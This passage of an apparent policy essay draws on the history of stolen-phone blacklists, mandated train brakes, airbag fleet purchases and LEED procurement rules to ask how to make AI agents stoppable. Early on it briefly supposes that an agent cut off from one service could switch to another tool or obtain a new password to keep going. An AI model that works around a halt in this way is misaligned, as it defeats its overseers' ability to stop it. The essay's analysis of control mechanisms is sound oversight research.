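Farrell found that the system had achieved little in two decades. By 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to the database, and another 16 had connected some. A thief could sell the phone in a country outside the system or change its number. Britain banned changing the numbers in 2002, but one study later estimated that 5% to 8% of phones in use there had altered numbers.

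British networks promised in 2006 to blacklist at least 80% of stolen handsets and to share the details within 48 hours. The industry then evaluated its own performance and declared success. Farrell called for an independent evaluation and suggested that researchers pose as customers to find out how often networks fail to blacklist a phone reported stolen. Like the test with dummy rejections, this would check what the cut-off does instead of relying on the supplier's account.

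Cutting an AI agent off from one service could fail the way blacklisting stolen phones did. A blacklisted phone still worked on networks that had not blocked it, or once it had a new identity number. An agent could similarly switch to another tool or obtain a new password.

### Brakes under one person's control

In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, so that the engineer driving a train "can control its speed", as Perez recounts. Until then, brakemen had slowed many freight trains by turning hand brakes on individual cars. The railways paid for the equipment and had until 1898 to install it, a deadline regulators later extended to 1900. The same law required automatic couplers, which spared workers from stepping between cars to connect them, so a later fall in injuries can't simply be credited to the brakes.

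A train is much easier to stop than an AI agent because its cars are physically connected and one person can brake them all. Perez treats stopping agentic AI as a separate kind of problem because many companies share control and the system may work around a halt.

But railways also had to make their brakes compatible, since a train could include cars from several companies. The AI developer, the software firm and the mail service in the recruitment example have no equivalent duty to respond to a common stop signal.

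### Governments as early buyers

Governments can also encourage a safety feature by buying it. In the mid-1980s, when few new cars had airbags, the US government gave Ford a guaranteed customer by ordering about 5,000 cars with driver's airbags for its own fleet. But a 1984 federal rule was about to require automatic crash protection in new cars, which manufacturers could provide with airbags or automatic seat belts. The later spread of airbags therefore doesn't show how much the order contributed.

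Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used data from 2001 to 2008 and a proper comparison group to test whether private developers in those cities adopted LEED too, even though the rules did not apply to them.

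Cities with purchasing rules were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than those without, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of local environmental enthusiasm. They kept only the groups that included both cities with a rule and cities without one, which left 26 with a rule and 180 without. They then weighted the cities without a rule so that they counted equally with the cities that had one in each group. For example, in a group with two cities that had a rule and eight that didn't, each of the eight counted as a quarter of a city.

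For each year since a city adopted its rule, private developers there registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, measured against an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the whole period. The direct effect on city governments' own buildings was only 0.56 more registrations a year, so the private increase was nearly four times as large.

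Officials in those cities might also have favoured green buildings when granting permits. To check this, Simcoe and Toffel examined 80 neighbouring cities that had no purchasing rule and whose officials made their own permit decisions. Private registrations there were still 12% higher than in comparable cities. Cities with a rule also had 22% more LEED-accredited professionals, and their neighbours had 10% more, though the evidence for the 22% figure is weaker.

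A second analysis compared the same cities before and after they adopted a rule. It also found faster growth, but the result for cities with a rule was not statistically significant. Private registrations in those cities hadn't been growing unusually fast before the rule, which makes a real effect more plausible. Still, 26 cities is a small sample, and unmeasured differences could explain some of the gap.

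Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were reluctant to build green without trained architects and contractors, who were reluctant to train without customers. If the rules had mainly raised awareness of LEED, the effect should have been stronger in environmentally minded cities, but it wasn't clearly stronger there.

Private developers also had a financial reason to follow. Other studies found that LEED buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Companies that buy AI agents have not yet shown that they will pay a comparable premium for a better way to interrupt them.

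Most of the city rules named LEED, which gave suppliers a common target. The GSA clause for US government AI contracts requires only "commercially reasonable means" of intervention, so a software firm that builds a stop to satisfy one agency can't be sure that the next customer will want the same thing. Naming a test and a maximum stopping time would give suppliers a clear target, although Simcoe and Toffel warn that a government can lock a market into the wrong standard. They also didn't measure whether the additional LEED buildings used less energy. Similarly, a count of AI agents with a certified stop wouldn't show how much harm the stops prevent.

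### How AI agents compare

| Condition | Where it helped | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can test the feature | Anyone can lock a phone and try to use it | Mostly met for a simple halt, but not for a safe state |
| One party controls the stop | A train's engineer; a trading firm cancelling its own orders | Met only if every harmful action passes through one gateway |
| The need to stop is obvious | A phone's owner usually knows that it has gone | Often not met |
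| Large buyers or markets set the terms | California for phones; city governments for buildings | Partly met by government contracts |
| Buyers use a common standard | LEED | Not yet met |

Updates complicate even the condition that AI agents come closest to meeting. The brakes on a railway car stay the same until somebody replaces them, but the software firm may change its agent's language model next month, so the retailer would have to repeat its test with dummy emails after each important update.

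Control is easier to concentrate than it may seem. The retailer could require in the contract that the recruitment agent reach applicants only through one mail gateway, which the retailer can block. This would be much harder to require of a coding agent that works on live servers at several cloud companies.

The condition most often missing from AI mandates is an obvious trigger. The owner of a stolen phone doesn't have to interpret a pattern of scores before locking it, but Knight's staff had to recognise the fault, find its source and decide whether to disconnect while the losses grew. Laws that require only a stop button for AI leave the recruiter in a similar position to Knight's staff, unless her employer adds an automatic trigger, such as one based on the count of blank scores.

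The presence of large buyers is the condition that could change fastest. California had enough customers to influence phones sold across the country, and local governments were important customers for builders. The federal government could have a similar influence on suppliers that sell the same AI agent to both federal agencies and companies. But a small firm that sells recruitment software only to retailers could ignore the government's terms without losing a customer.
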